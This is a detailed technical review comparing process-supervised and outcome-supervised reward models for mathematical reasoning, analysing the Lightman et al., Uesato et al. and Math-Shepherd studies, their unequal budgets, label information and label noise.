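Lightman and colleagues divided the test problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM beat the ORM in all five. On the easiest group, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, because more samples included more wrong solutions that it mistakenly scored highly, while the PRM held steady. Extra samples helped most on the hardest group, where the generator may need hundreds of attempts to write one good solution. Each group has only about 100 problems, so the gap within any one group is uncertain by several points.

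MATH problems appear on many websites, so GPT-4's pretraining data may have included some of the test problems. The team removed matching text from MathMix but could not rule out reworded copies. They expected any leak to help all three methods about equally. As a check, they also tested the methods on questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams for American high-school students and from the AMC maths competitions, all published after the pretraining data was complete. This time each method chose among 100 solutions.

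| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(The text of the study gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234, and the overall figures for the PRM and for voting come out right only with 234.)

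The PRM's lead over the ORM here is 9.1 points, or about 21 questions. With so few questions, that is again a little over two standard errors. The exam questions and the MATH problems are separate samples, so two results of this size in the same direction are much less likely to be due to chance than either alone, though both come from the same pair of trained models.

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. It beats majority voting overall only because of the AMC questions, which are the closest to its training problems. The gap between the PRM and the ORM is smallest on the AMC (about three questions out of 84) and largest on calculus (eight out of 45). The ORM may therefore generalise less well to unfamiliar material, although the numbers are too small to be reliable. The exams include physics and chemistry, but all the questions are short and have checkable answers,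 and OpenAI says in its announcement that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond maths.

### The small-scale experiment

The large-scale PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the supervision. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues needed to train many reward models on identical solutions with different labels, and human labels were too expensive for that. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training the large PRM took about 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The main expense was the labels. Even at five seconds each, a low guess for checking a step of competition maths, 800,000 labels would take about 1,100 hours.

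The team therefore had the large PRM do the labelling. They built smaller models, similar in design to GPT-4 but with about 200 times less pretraining compute, and drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator. If they used all 12,000 training problems, the largest dataset had 2.4 million solutions, about 32 times as many as PRM800K. They then trained three series of small reward models on exactly the same solutions, each with its own kind of label:

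- **Step labels from the large PRM.** Any step that the large PRM considers wrong with a probability above 20% counts as incorrect, and the labels stop there.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A solution counts as correct only if every step passes the same test.
- **Final-answer checking.** A solution counts as correct if its answer matches the key.

The threshold is 20% and not 50% because the large PRM leans slightly towards approving steps. The team describes the exact value as arbitrary.

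If the large PRM spots the errors at step 3 of solutions B (wrong answer) and C (right answer) to the earlier pencil problem, the labels differ as follows.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Outcome labels from the large PRM | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Final-answer checking | correct | incorrect | correct |

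Final-answer checking and the large PRM's outcome labels differ mainly on false positives like solution C, so the gap between those two series roughly measures how much harm false positives do. The large PRM provides both the outcome labels and the step labels, so the gap between those two series roughly measures how much it helps to know where the error is.

The team used each reward model to choose among 500 solutions, and the one trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. They also took the best model from each series and varied the number of solutions it chose from. The ranking was the same, and the model trained on the large PRM's outcome labels did noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer checking.

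The study reports these results only as curves. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates from the curves that outcome supervision reached about 52% and process supervision about 8 points more. It also converts the 8 points into compute. The large ORM, with 200 times more pretraining compute, reached 72%, a gain of 20 points. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times more compute. This estimate is very rough because it fits the line to only two data points.

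The curves show the average and spread over three training runs with different random seeds. The spread reflects variation between training runs, which the large-scale results don't measure. It doesn't reflect variation from the choice of test problems, because every run was tested on the same 500. With 500 problems, a gap between 52% and 60% is about 2.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. As before, a paired test would probably give stronger evidence of a difference.

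It is debatable which series is the proper baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large PRM's outcome labels but leave the judgment to readers. They think MATH has more false positives than most fields, so final-answer checking makes outcome supervision look worse there than it would elsewhere. But the PRM's labels are not outcome supervision in the usual sense, because the model was trained on 800,000 human step labels and inspected every step to produce them. Someone with only an answer key would get the results on the final-answer curve. The wider gap is therefore the relevant one for choosing between the two methods on MATH, though the narrower gap is more informative about why step labels help.

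Even in this experiment, the two models score solutions differently at test time. The small PRM multiplies its scores for every step, while the ORM gives one score at the end. Because the labels and the scoring rule both differ, the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from each.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Active learning means labelling the examples likely to teach the model the most. The team used it to collect PRM800K but could not afford to collect a second large human-labelled dataset without it for comparison. They instead tested its effect on the small models, again with the large PRM as labeller.

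Lightman and colleagues trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 further solutions to each problem. From these they built training sets in which 80% were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whatever their answer. The large PRM then labelled them. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimate that labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

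The largest actively chosen dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. The team's best explanation is that 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 available, which leaves less room to be selective.

The OpenAI researchers also tried retraining the selecting model as new labels came in, as they had when collecting PRM800K. The process was unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from a single round of selection. They still expect some form of retraining to help but say they have no concrete evidence. The 2.6 figure therefore supports choosing convincing mistakes for labelling, but it does not show that the ten rounds of retraining behind PRM800K were worthwhile.

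### Why step labels might help: credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a long sequence of actions caused the result. An ORM's training labels mark a solution as wrong but not where it went wrong, so the ORM must learn to locate errors itself to judge new solutions well. Lightman and colleagues think this explains the PRM's advantage. They add that the problem is worst on hard questions, where most solutions contain an error, so one more solution labelled wrong gives the ORM very little information.

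Step labels can carry much more information than outcome labels, especially on problems the generator rarely solves. Suppose the generator solves a problem 5% of the time. The outcome label on a random solution then carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, because the solution is almost always wrong. If each solution has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be at any of them, knowing its position adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for every wrong solution. The step labels then carry about 3.4 bits on average, twelve times as much. If the generator solves the problem half the time, the outcome label carries 1 bit and the step labels carry about 2.7 bits. A model may use only part of this information.

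The small-scale experiment fits this explanation, since step labels beat outcome labels from the same judge. The breakdown by difficulty fits it less well, because the PRM led across the whole range, whereas one might expect a smaller gap on easy problems if outcome labels fail on hard ones. The explanation could still hold, since an ORM that learned little from the hard training problems may also judge easy test problems poorly. But the study has no experiment that varies the difficulty of the training problems.

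Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether the disadvantage is fundamental. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward for each sequence of H steps and fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals. They prove that the error in judging any policy (a way of choosing steps) is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

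Here n is the number of labelled sequences, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C measures how much more often any particular step occurs under the policy than in the training data. Process supervision also depends on C, so they conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. If so, any gap found in experiments probably reflects the algorithms used.

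The theorem is a weaker rebuttal than it first appears, because a power of H can matter a great deal in practice. To keep the error fixed, the bound requires n to grow with H³. Guarantees for process supervision can also worsen with length, but a tenfold reduction in labels from process supervision would be compatible with the result. The bound also depends on C, and the theorem is useful because many sequences can pass through the same step, as many chess games reach the same position. When a language model writes a solution, however, what comes next depends on all the text so far. If the whole text counts as the current state, only one solution leads to any given final state, and C becomes as large as the measure over complete sequences that the theorem was meant to avoid.

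Step scores are hard to learn from final answers alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. The obvious method is to have the model estimate, at each step, the probability that an error has already happened, take the highest estimate as the verdict on the solution, and train that verdict against the final answer. When they tried this, the model quickly turned into an ORM. It made a meaningful prediction only at the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else, because any error has already happened by the last step, so the estimate there is enough to determine the verdict.

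Their remedy is to count every step but give more weight to those that look wrong. The verdict is a weighted average of the estimated error probabilities, where step t has probability pₜ and a weight proportional to exp(pₜ/α). A small α brings the verdict close to the highest probability, and a large α brings it close to the plain average. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and α = 0.2, the verdict is 0.76, compared with 0.33 for the plain average. Reward models trained this way were better at finding errors and at best-of-N than earlier ones that also learned only from final answers. That supports the view that part of the ORM's handicap comes from how it is trained, but the comparison was with other outcome-trained models. The method also has the problem of false positives, because the final-answer label marks solution C as free of errors.

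### Does scale explain the 2022 result?

Lightman and colleagues explain the DeepMind tie by saying that a little process supervision matched a lot of outcome supervision. They base this on the small-scale curves, which also lead them to believe that process supervision pulls ahead once there are more labels.

In the DeepMind study, Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on about 440 times as many solutions as their PRM (some 683,000 against 1,560). OpenAI's small-scale curves run from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, so they allow comparisons only up to 200 to 1, and applying them to the DeepMind study means extrapolating. The inequality also matters more than the small number of labels, because step labels were ahead even with one solution per problem when both sides had the same solutions.

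The explanation also applies only to DeepMind's comparison of reward models. DeepMind's main result was a tie between two generators, which the OpenAI experiments did not test.

Problem difficulty is the main rival explanation. The OpenAI team changed the base model, the amount of feedback and the dataset together. Their small-scale results suggest that process supervision can help even without a very large model, but they ran no comparison on GSM8K, so they could not separate the effect of harder problems from that of more labels.

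Later work with PRM800K suggests that difficulty matters. *SCAN* (2025), a study of automatic step labelling, includes a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The model chose among eight solutions from a generator of the same size. Compared with the generator's single most probable solution, this raised accuracy from 95.6% to 97.0% on GSM8K, from 83.6% to 87.6% on MATH, and from 40.6% to 45.0% on a set of olympiad problems. These are gains over using no reward model, not over an ORM, but a total gain of 1.4 points on GSM8K leaves very little room for a difference between two kinds of reward model.

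## What the two studies did not hold equal

In both studies, one kind of supervision had more labels, more sampled solutions, a better starting point or more tuning than the other. Some of these advantages favored outcome supervision and others favored process supervision, so the published gaps mix the effects of the feedback and the unequal budgets.

### Five budgets

A comparison can match at least five kinds of spending:

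- Human labels: the time people spend writing answers, writing solutions or judging steps.
- Label-making compute: the computation that produces labelled solutions, such as sampling many attempts and checking their answers, or running a large model as a judge.
- Training compute: the computation that trains the generator or reward model on those labels.
- Tuning effort: the number of settings, scoring rules and training runs that a team tries before it reports a result.
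- Test-time compute: the number of solutions sampled per test problem, and the cost of scoring them.

Matching one of these factors does not match the others. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a design that controls training compute. It compares four reward systems in three compute bands, using the same generator and nine sizes of the small trainable add-on that learns from the rewards, for 108 runs in total. One reward depends only on the final answer, and another adds a process-style signal to it. This makes the runs within a band comparable, but does not by itself account for the human work behind a reward model.

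The compute used to make labels is harder to summarise. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) divides a reward model's quality by its labelling time, then divides the result by the same ratio for a baseline. Suppose a baseline solves 60% of problems after ten hours of labelling and a faster method solves 50% after one hour. The faster method scores (50/1)/(60/10), or about 8.3, although it solves fewer problems. The ratio does not show which method would solve more problems if both had ten hours.

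### The audit

The last column of the next table shows which side had the larger budget or the better start, regardless of which side won. The 1.2 million figure assumes that the OpenAI team used all 12,000 training problems for the ORM.

| Comparison | Budget | Outcome side | Process side | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, generators | Human labels | A final answer of 1–4 tokens per problem | A written solution of hundreds of tokens per problem | Process |
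| 2022, generators | Label-making compute | About 3.4 million sampled solutions | None | Outcome |
| 2022, reward models | Human labels | None beyond the answer key | First mistake marked in 1,560 solutions | Process |
| 2022, reward models | Label-making compute | Up to 683,000 solutions | 1,560 solutions | Outcome |
| 2022, reward models | Training compute (starting point) | Fine-tuned generator | Trained ORM | Process |
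| 2022, reward models | Human labels (which problems) | All 7,118 | 530, all of which majority voting got wrong | Unknown |
| 2022, reward models | Tuning effort | Generator's settings, plus dropout | Learning rate 20 times lower | Unknown |
| 2022, reward models | Test-time compute | 96 solutions | 96 solutions | Neither |
| 2023, large scale | Human labels | None beyond the answer key | About 800,000 step labels | Process |
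| 2023, large scale | Label-making compute (number) | About 1.2 million solutions | 75,000 solutions | Outcome |
| 2023, large scale | Label-making compute (selection) | Random | Mostly convincing wrong answers | Process |
| 2023, large scale | Training compute | One pass, 1.2 million solutions | Two passes, 150,000 solutions | Outcome |
| 2023, large scale | Tuning effort | Little sensitivity to most settings | Sweep of settings, four scoring rules | Process |
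| 2023, large scale | Test-time compute | 1,860 solutions | 1,860 solutions | Neither |
| 2023, small scale | Human labels | None, or the large PRM's 800,000 | The large PRM's 800,000 | Process, or neither |

The 3.4 million samples in the second row come from drawing 96 for each of 7,118 problems in each of five rounds of expert iteration. Fine-tuning needed no sampling, and its 70 updates of 256 solutions processed about 18,000 written solutions, counting repeats. The 2022 tie was therefore between fine-tuning, which used a lot of human writing, and expert iteration, which used a lot of computation. Whether it favours outcome supervision depends on whether human writing or computation is scarcer.

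The ORM had 683,000 solutions available, but it may have trained on only about half of them. Uesato and colleagues report, in a list of less carefully checked observations, that the ORM took roughly 20 times as many training steps as fine-tuning. That would be about 1,400 steps, or some 358,000 solutions at 256 per step. The 440 to 1 ratio given earlier is therefore an upper limit, and the ratio in the data actually used for training may be nearer to 230 to 1.

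The 2022 PRM began with the trained ORM's weights. The team then trained it at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the generator, so each update moved the weights less. The PRM was therefore the ORM adjusted slightly using 1,560 solutions. This probably helped it, since it had too little data to learn from scratch, but it also made a large difference between the two models unlikely in either direction. The ORM for the fine-tuned generator also had some process supervision, because its starting weights had already been trained on GSM8K's written solutions.

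Labelling only the problems that majority voting got wrong could help or hurt the reward model. These problems leave the most room for a better reward model to improve results, and each supplied both right and wrong solutions. But they make up only 530 of 7,118 problems, and a reward model trained on them may misjudge ordinary solutions to easier problems.

In the OpenAI study, the ORM trained on about eight times as many solutions as the PRM, even counting the PRM's second pass over its data. Lightman and colleagues found that a second pass helped the PRM when the dataset was small and mattered less as the dataset grew.

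The selection of solutions is a more serious inequality. If the 2.6-fold gain that OpenAI measured on small models also holds at large scale, the PRM's 75,000 selected solutions were worth about 195,000 random ones, still about a sixth of the ORM's total. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a gain of similar size with a different selection rule. They gave a PRM many output heads that each made a prediction, and requested labels only when the heads disagreed or their average was uncertain. At half the labelling budget, this PRM matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions at finding the first error, and beat random selection by 3.3 points. They chose the rule's two thresholds from a grid of twelve combinations, using a pool of solutions that already had labels. The reported saving therefore doesn't account for this search,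 although most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

The study leaves open whether the ORM could have gained as much from selected data. Lightman and colleagues tried adding PRM800K's solutions to the ORM's random samples and saw no improvement. They did not train an ORM on PRM800K alone, because most of its solutions are wrong and the training data would have been badly skewed. Neither decision is unreasonable, but PRM800K contains wrong solutions that successive PRMs had scored highly, and they did not collect the equivalent for the ORM.

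The PRM also had more tuning. The team searched for good training settings on roughly the first tenth of PRM800K and compared four scoring rules on the test problems. For the ORM, they report only that most settings made little difference within a reasonable range. The scoring rule can decide which method wins. *SPARE* (2025), a study of automatic step labelling, found that with about 40,000 training examples, PRMs sometimes did worse than ORMs when the score was the product or the minimum of the step scores. The last step's score worked best, and the study used it for all its PRM results. In the OpenAI study, however, the choice of rule made less than a point of difference.

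The small-scale experiment removes the differences in the number and selection of solutions, but it does not account for the human step labels behind the large PRM's verdicts. Jia and colleagues point out that the terms ORM and PRM describe ways of training a model, and that the data for either can come from the other kind of supervision. The small ORM, for example, learned from the large PRM's verdicts.

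### Answer keys inside the process-supervised models

Neither PRM learned from step judgements alone. The DeepMind PRM started from the ORM, its annotators could consult worked solutions, and the team used the answer key to identify the problems that majority voting had got wrong.

OpenAI showed its labellers the correct final answer because seeing it sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The answer key also determined most of what they read, because it was needed to tell convincing wrong answers from solutions that the PRM rightly rated highly.

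Both studies compare outcome information alone with outcome information plus step labels. This comparison makes sense for maths, where answer keys are common. It is less informative for fields without answer keys, where labellers would make more mistakes and researchers could not use the keys to find the most useful solutions to label.

### How much information a label carries

An outcome label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. For a ten-step solution, a label that gives the position of the first error has eleven possible values, one for each step and one for "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits.

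The two labels reach these maxima at different success rates. The outcome label carries a full bit only if the generator is right half the time, and the step label then carries 2.7 times as much, as calculated earlier. The step label reaches 3.5 bits only if all eleven cases are equally likely, which means the generator is right one time in eleven. At that rate the outcome label carries 0.44 bits, an eighth as much as the step label.

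Outcome labels for the same problem overlap heavily, so multiplying by the number of solutions, which would give the 2022 ORM hundreds of times as much information as the PRM, overstates the difference. Suppose the 96 solutions to one problem end in 20 different answers. Anyone who knows which of the 20 is correct, or that none of them is, can work out all 96 labels. There are 21 possibilities, so the labels together carry at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. Step labels, by contrast, come from reading each solution separately.

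The next table applies this to both studies, assuming 20 different answers per problem. It uses the average of 6.3 labelled steps per solution for the 2022 study and ten steps for the 2023 study.

| | Outcome labels, at most | Step labels, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 reward models | 7,118 problems × 4.4 = 31,000 bits | 1,560 solutions × 2.9 = 4,500 bits |
| 2023 large-scale reward models | 12,000 problems × 4.4 = 53,000 bits | 75,000 solutions × 3.5 = 260,000 bits |

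By this count, the outcome side had about seven times as much information as the process side in 2022, but about a fifth as much in 2023. The assumption of 20 answers matters little, because the 2023 figure for outcome labels would be only 80,000 bits even if all 100 of the ORM's solutions to each problem ended in different answers.

The figures are rough upper limits. Solutions to the same problem share steps, so their step labels overlap, and in 2023 the answer check had already shown that most of the labelled solutions contained an error. How much a model learns also depends on more than the information in the labels. Ninety-six differently worded solutions give it more practice than one, even if a single answer determines all their labels. Still, the balance moved in the direction one would expect if the amount of supervision helps explain why the two studies disagree.

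Theoretical results put the advantage of step labels per example in a similar range. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for solutions of n steps, outcome supervision needs on the order of n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision to reach the same error in checking solutions, because it has to search for the faulty step. The ratio n/ln n is about 4.3 for ten steps, 6.7 for 20 and 21.7 for 100. The result holds only if the model in question meets a condition that the paper calls chain non-redundancy.

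This is compatible with the bound from Jia and colleagues described earlier, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n and their result allows larger factors than that.

*CoT Information* (2025) is the closest theory for the two DeepMind generators. It compares learning from final answers with learning from worked solutions (CoT is short for "chain of thought", or written reasoning). With answers alone, the number of examples needed to reach error ε grows as d/ε, where d measures how varied the candidate models are. With worked solutions it grows as d/I(ε), where I(ε) measures how well the steps distinguish a good model from one whose error exceeds ε. If ε is 0.01 and I(ε) is 0.1, worked solutions cut the number of examples tenfold, but this reduction disappears if the steps reveal little beyond the answer.

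On GSM8K, where a solution has about six steps, n/ln n is a little over 3. An advantage of that size could not make up for a 200-to-1 shortage, which is another reason to think the 2022 PRM got much of its accuracy from the ORM it started from.

### Do the two kinds of label cost the same?

Lightman and colleagues' argument that both kinds of label take similar human effort fails where an answer key exists, as noted earlier, and also where a person could make one. Once someone has solved a problem, a computer can compare that answer with any number of solutions, while step labels require a person to read each solution.

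PRM800K records the time spent labelling each solution. In one published entry, a labeller spent 278 seconds checking a solution for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and marked the third step as the first error because it factorises 200,000 wrongly. If every solution took that long, labelling 75,000 would take about 5,800 hours, though one entry can't establish the average. Solving each of the 12,000 problems once at the same pace would take about 930 hours. The two totals would be equal only if solving a problem took about six times as long as checking one attempt at it.

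The argument for equal cost does hold for proofs or legal arguments, where no short answer settles whether the work is right. But a team labelling steps there would have no correct answers to show its labellers and no quick way to find convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues had both, and these helped produce the advantage they measured for process supervision, but their argument about cost does not apply in the setting they studied.

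### "Less data" and "less label supervision"

The two papers seem to contradict each other about the 2022 result. In their abstract, Uesato and colleagues write that outcome supervision reached similar final-answer error "with less label supervision". Lightman and colleagues write that in the same study process supervision achieved its results "with less data".

Both statements are correct. Uesato and colleagues compare the two generators by how much people had to write, which was far less for the outcome-supervised generator. The "less data" statement applies to the reward models, where the PRM learned from far fewer solutions than the ORM. A computer labeled almost all of the ORM's data by comparing answers, so no one had to read those solutions.

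Neither count includes all of the DeepMind team's annotation. Before removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the team had labels for 675 problems, or about 2,000 solutions, and two people read the solutions to a fifth of the problems. Measuring trace error took another 4,000 readings, more than the PRM's training labels had needed.

### Which explanation of the disagreement does the evidence support?

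Chance could account for a good part of the difference between the two studies' reward-model results. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 0.7 points in 2022, with a standard error of 1.4, and 5.8 points in 2023, with a standard error of 2.7. The leads differ by 5.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.4² + 2.7²), or about 3.0. The difference is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. The small-scale experiment, however, adds independent evidence of a gap on MATH.

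If the difference is real, it has three obvious possible explanations: OpenAI used a stronger base model, harder problems and many more step labels. The small-scale experiment counts against the base model explanation because the gap also appeared in much weaker models, although their labels came from a reward model built on GPT-4.

The evidence on harder problems is mixed. MATH is much harder than GSM8K, but OpenAI's generator was also much stronger than DeepMind's. Under majority voting, OpenAI's generator got 30.4% of its MATH test problems wrong and DeepMind's got 22.3% of its GSM8K test problems wrong, so the two datasets were not far apart in difficulty for their generators. MATH solutions do have more steps, so step labels can add more information.

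*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also found an advantage for process supervision on GSM8K itself. A small model that began at 33.1% on the test set reached 63.7% after reinforcement learning with step rewards, and 53.8% with final-answer rewards. That gap is about five standard errors on 1,319 problems, so step feedback can help even on easy arithmetic. But this experiment trained the generator, not a reward model, and GSM8K was hard for a model that started by failing two thirds of it. Results also seem to vary between runs or settings, because a reward weighted 90% towards outcomes and 10% towards steps gave 49.3%, worse than outcomes alone, which is odd if step rewards simply help.

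The number of step labels is still a plausible explanation, consistent with the bit count above. On OpenAI's curves, though, process supervision with few step labels ties with outcome supervision only if outcome supervision has many more solutions, as it did at DeepMind.

Lightman and colleagues do not discuss a fourth possible explanation for the studies' different results, which is the DeepMind PRM's starting point. A PRM that starts from an ORM's weights and is trained gently on a small dataset should give results close to that ORM's, on easy and hard problems alike. A PRM trained on the same 1,560 solutions without the ORM's weights would have tested this, but the DeepMind study does not report one. The evidence therefore suggests that a stronger base model is not necessary to explain the difference, but it cannot separate the effects of problem difficulty, the number of labels and the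 PRM's starting point.

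## Step labels made by compute instead of people

PRM800K needed about 800,000 human judgements, which few research groups could pay for. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, it has a model try several times to finish the solution from there, and calls the step good if the model can still reach the right answer. These labels come from the same answer key that outcome supervision uses, so the main difference between an ORM and a PRM of this kind is whether compute goes into sampling more solutions (ORM) or many endings for each solution (PRM).

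### Labels from rollouts

The method cuts a solution after step i and gives the problem and the steps so far to a second model, called the completer. The completer writes N rollouts, which end in the answers a₁ to a_N. A computer compares these with the correct answer a* and turns the result into a Monte Carlo step label in one of two ways:

- hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, otherwise 0
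- soft label = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N

In solution B to the pencil problem, step 3 wrongly claims that 90 ÷ 3 = 20. Most of eight rollouts from there would carry the 20 forward and answer 4. If one redid the division and reached the correct answer, 5, the soft label would be 1/8 and the hard label 1. In solution C, step 3 wrongly gives each class 9 pencils, but the natural next move, dividing by the remaining number, 3, leads to the right answer. If six of eight rollouts did that, the soft label would be 6/8 and the hard label again 1. A human annotator would mark both steps wrong.

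Wang and colleagues briefly trained a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and MATH, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used LLemma-7B, an open model for maths, as the completer and ran eight rollouts per step. They trained the PRMs on hard labels because these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline, and trained ORMs on the same solutions.

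### What the reward models achieved

In the next table, each method chose among 256 solutions per problem. The PRM's score for a solution is the lowest score it gave any step. The last two columns weight each solution's vote by its score. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Generator | Test set | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | ORM-weighted vote | PRM-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
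| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 83.9 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 86.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
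| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 35.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 38.0 | 38.3 |

With plain best-of-256, the PRM beats the ORM in all eight rows, by about one point on GSM8K and one to four points on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues read this as agreeing with both earlier studies, because the gap is small on the easy dataset and larger on the hard one. The eight wins are weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because the rows share test problems and, mostly, reward models. Even the largest gap, 4.1 points, is about 20 problems, or 1.3 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

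The PRM's lead also depends on how the scores are used, and it shrinks in all eight rows when they weight a vote. On GSM8K it is then at most 0.4 points, and the ORM is ahead for Mistral-7B. *SPARE* found that the rule for combining step scores can also decide whether a PRM beats an ORM. The rule that worked best there counts only the last step's score. With Monte Carlo labels, that rule would leave little difference between a PRM and an ORM. No steps remain after the last one, so its label, like the ORM's, is whether the answer is right.

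The team also tested both reward models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam of 33 questions, where solutions chosen by the PRM earned 9 more marks out of 100 than those chosen by the ORM. On MATH, their PRM did better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They attribute this to having about four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 and looking different from those of the open models under test, so the result doesn't show that a rollout label is as good as a human one.

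### What a rollout label costs

Suppose a solution has T steps of equal length, and the completer writes M rollouts after every step except the last. A rollout after step t covers the remaining T − t steps, or (T − t)/T of a solution. The total is

M × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] / T = M(T − 1)/2 solution-lengths

For eight steps and eight rollouts, this is 28 solution-lengths. Including the solution itself, a labelled training example takes 29 solution-lengths of sampling for the PRM and one for the ORM, so the same sampling compute would give the ORM about 29 times as many solutions. For the Math-Shepherd datasets, that would be about 4.9 million solutions to GSM8K problems and 7.8 million to MATH problems.

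Wang and colleagues instead compared the two models at equal numbers of solutions. They report that the PRM was about four points ahead when each had 10,000 training examples, and conclude that it uses data more efficiently. That holds per solution, but matching sampling compute would mean comparing the PRM trained on 10,000 examples with an ORM trained on 290,000, which is more than either dataset contains.

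The factor of 29 is an upper limit because it leaves out the compute used to train the reward model. If training on a solution takes k times as much compute as sampling it, the ORM can be trained on (29 + k)/(1 + k) times as many solutions as the PRM for the same total compute. A training pass takes roughly three times as many arithmetic operations as a single reading of the text, so if the reward model is the same size as the completer, k is about 3 and the ratio is 8. Math-Shepherd's reward model for GSM8K had 70 billion parameters and its completer had 7 billion, which makes k about 30 and the ratio 1.9. Sampling usually uses hardware less efficiently than training does, so the ratio in machine time would be higher.

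Extra solutions to the same problems also bring diminishing returns. The 4.9 million GSM8K solutions would come to about 650 per problem, and their labels would overlap heavily, as those of the 2022 ORM did. An ORM given equal compute might therefore still perform worse, but the Math-Shepherd experiments don't show whether it would.

### How noisy the labels are

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the automatic labels. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four rollouts matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Li and colleagues' method, which matches intermediate results, reached 75% on the same steps. The 86% figure does not cover the labels Wang's team trained on, which came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight rollouts.

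Accuracy fell when they used more than four rollouts. This can happen because a hard label, which counts a step as good if at least one rollout succeeds, can be wrong in two ways. If the completer recovers from a wrong step by luck 5% of the time, the chance of labeling that step good is 19% with four rollouts and 34% with eight. If the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a sound step, the chance of labeling that step bad is 81% with four rollouts and 66% with eight. More rollouts therefore increase the first error and reduce the second, and the best number depends on how strong the completer is for the problem.

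Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels. A completer did markedly worse when its training data excluded the problems that the 160 steps came from, so the labels are best on problems the completer has trained on.

Results that Fan and colleagues collected on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, show the effect of hard problems. Two of the reward models use the same seven-billion-parameter base, Qwen2.5-Math, but one learned from Math-Shepherd's labels and the other from PRM800K's.

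| Source of problems | Math-Shepherd labels | PRM800K labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 31.6 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.7 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 7.7 | 44.3 |

The two are close on grade-school problems but far apart on all harder ones. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because the datasets also differ in size and in the models that wrote the solutions. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a weak completer on hard problems.

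A label that measures whether the correct answer is reachable can also be high for a false step, and this appears to happen in one of Math-Shepherd's published examples. The problem asks for the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The PRM selected a solution that reaches the correct answer, −18, while the ORM gave a higher score to one that ends in −8. But the selected solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms, and the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The PRM gave this step a score of 0.85. The mistake cancels if it carries over into the seven-term sum, because the two sums still differ only by the seventh term, which must be zero.

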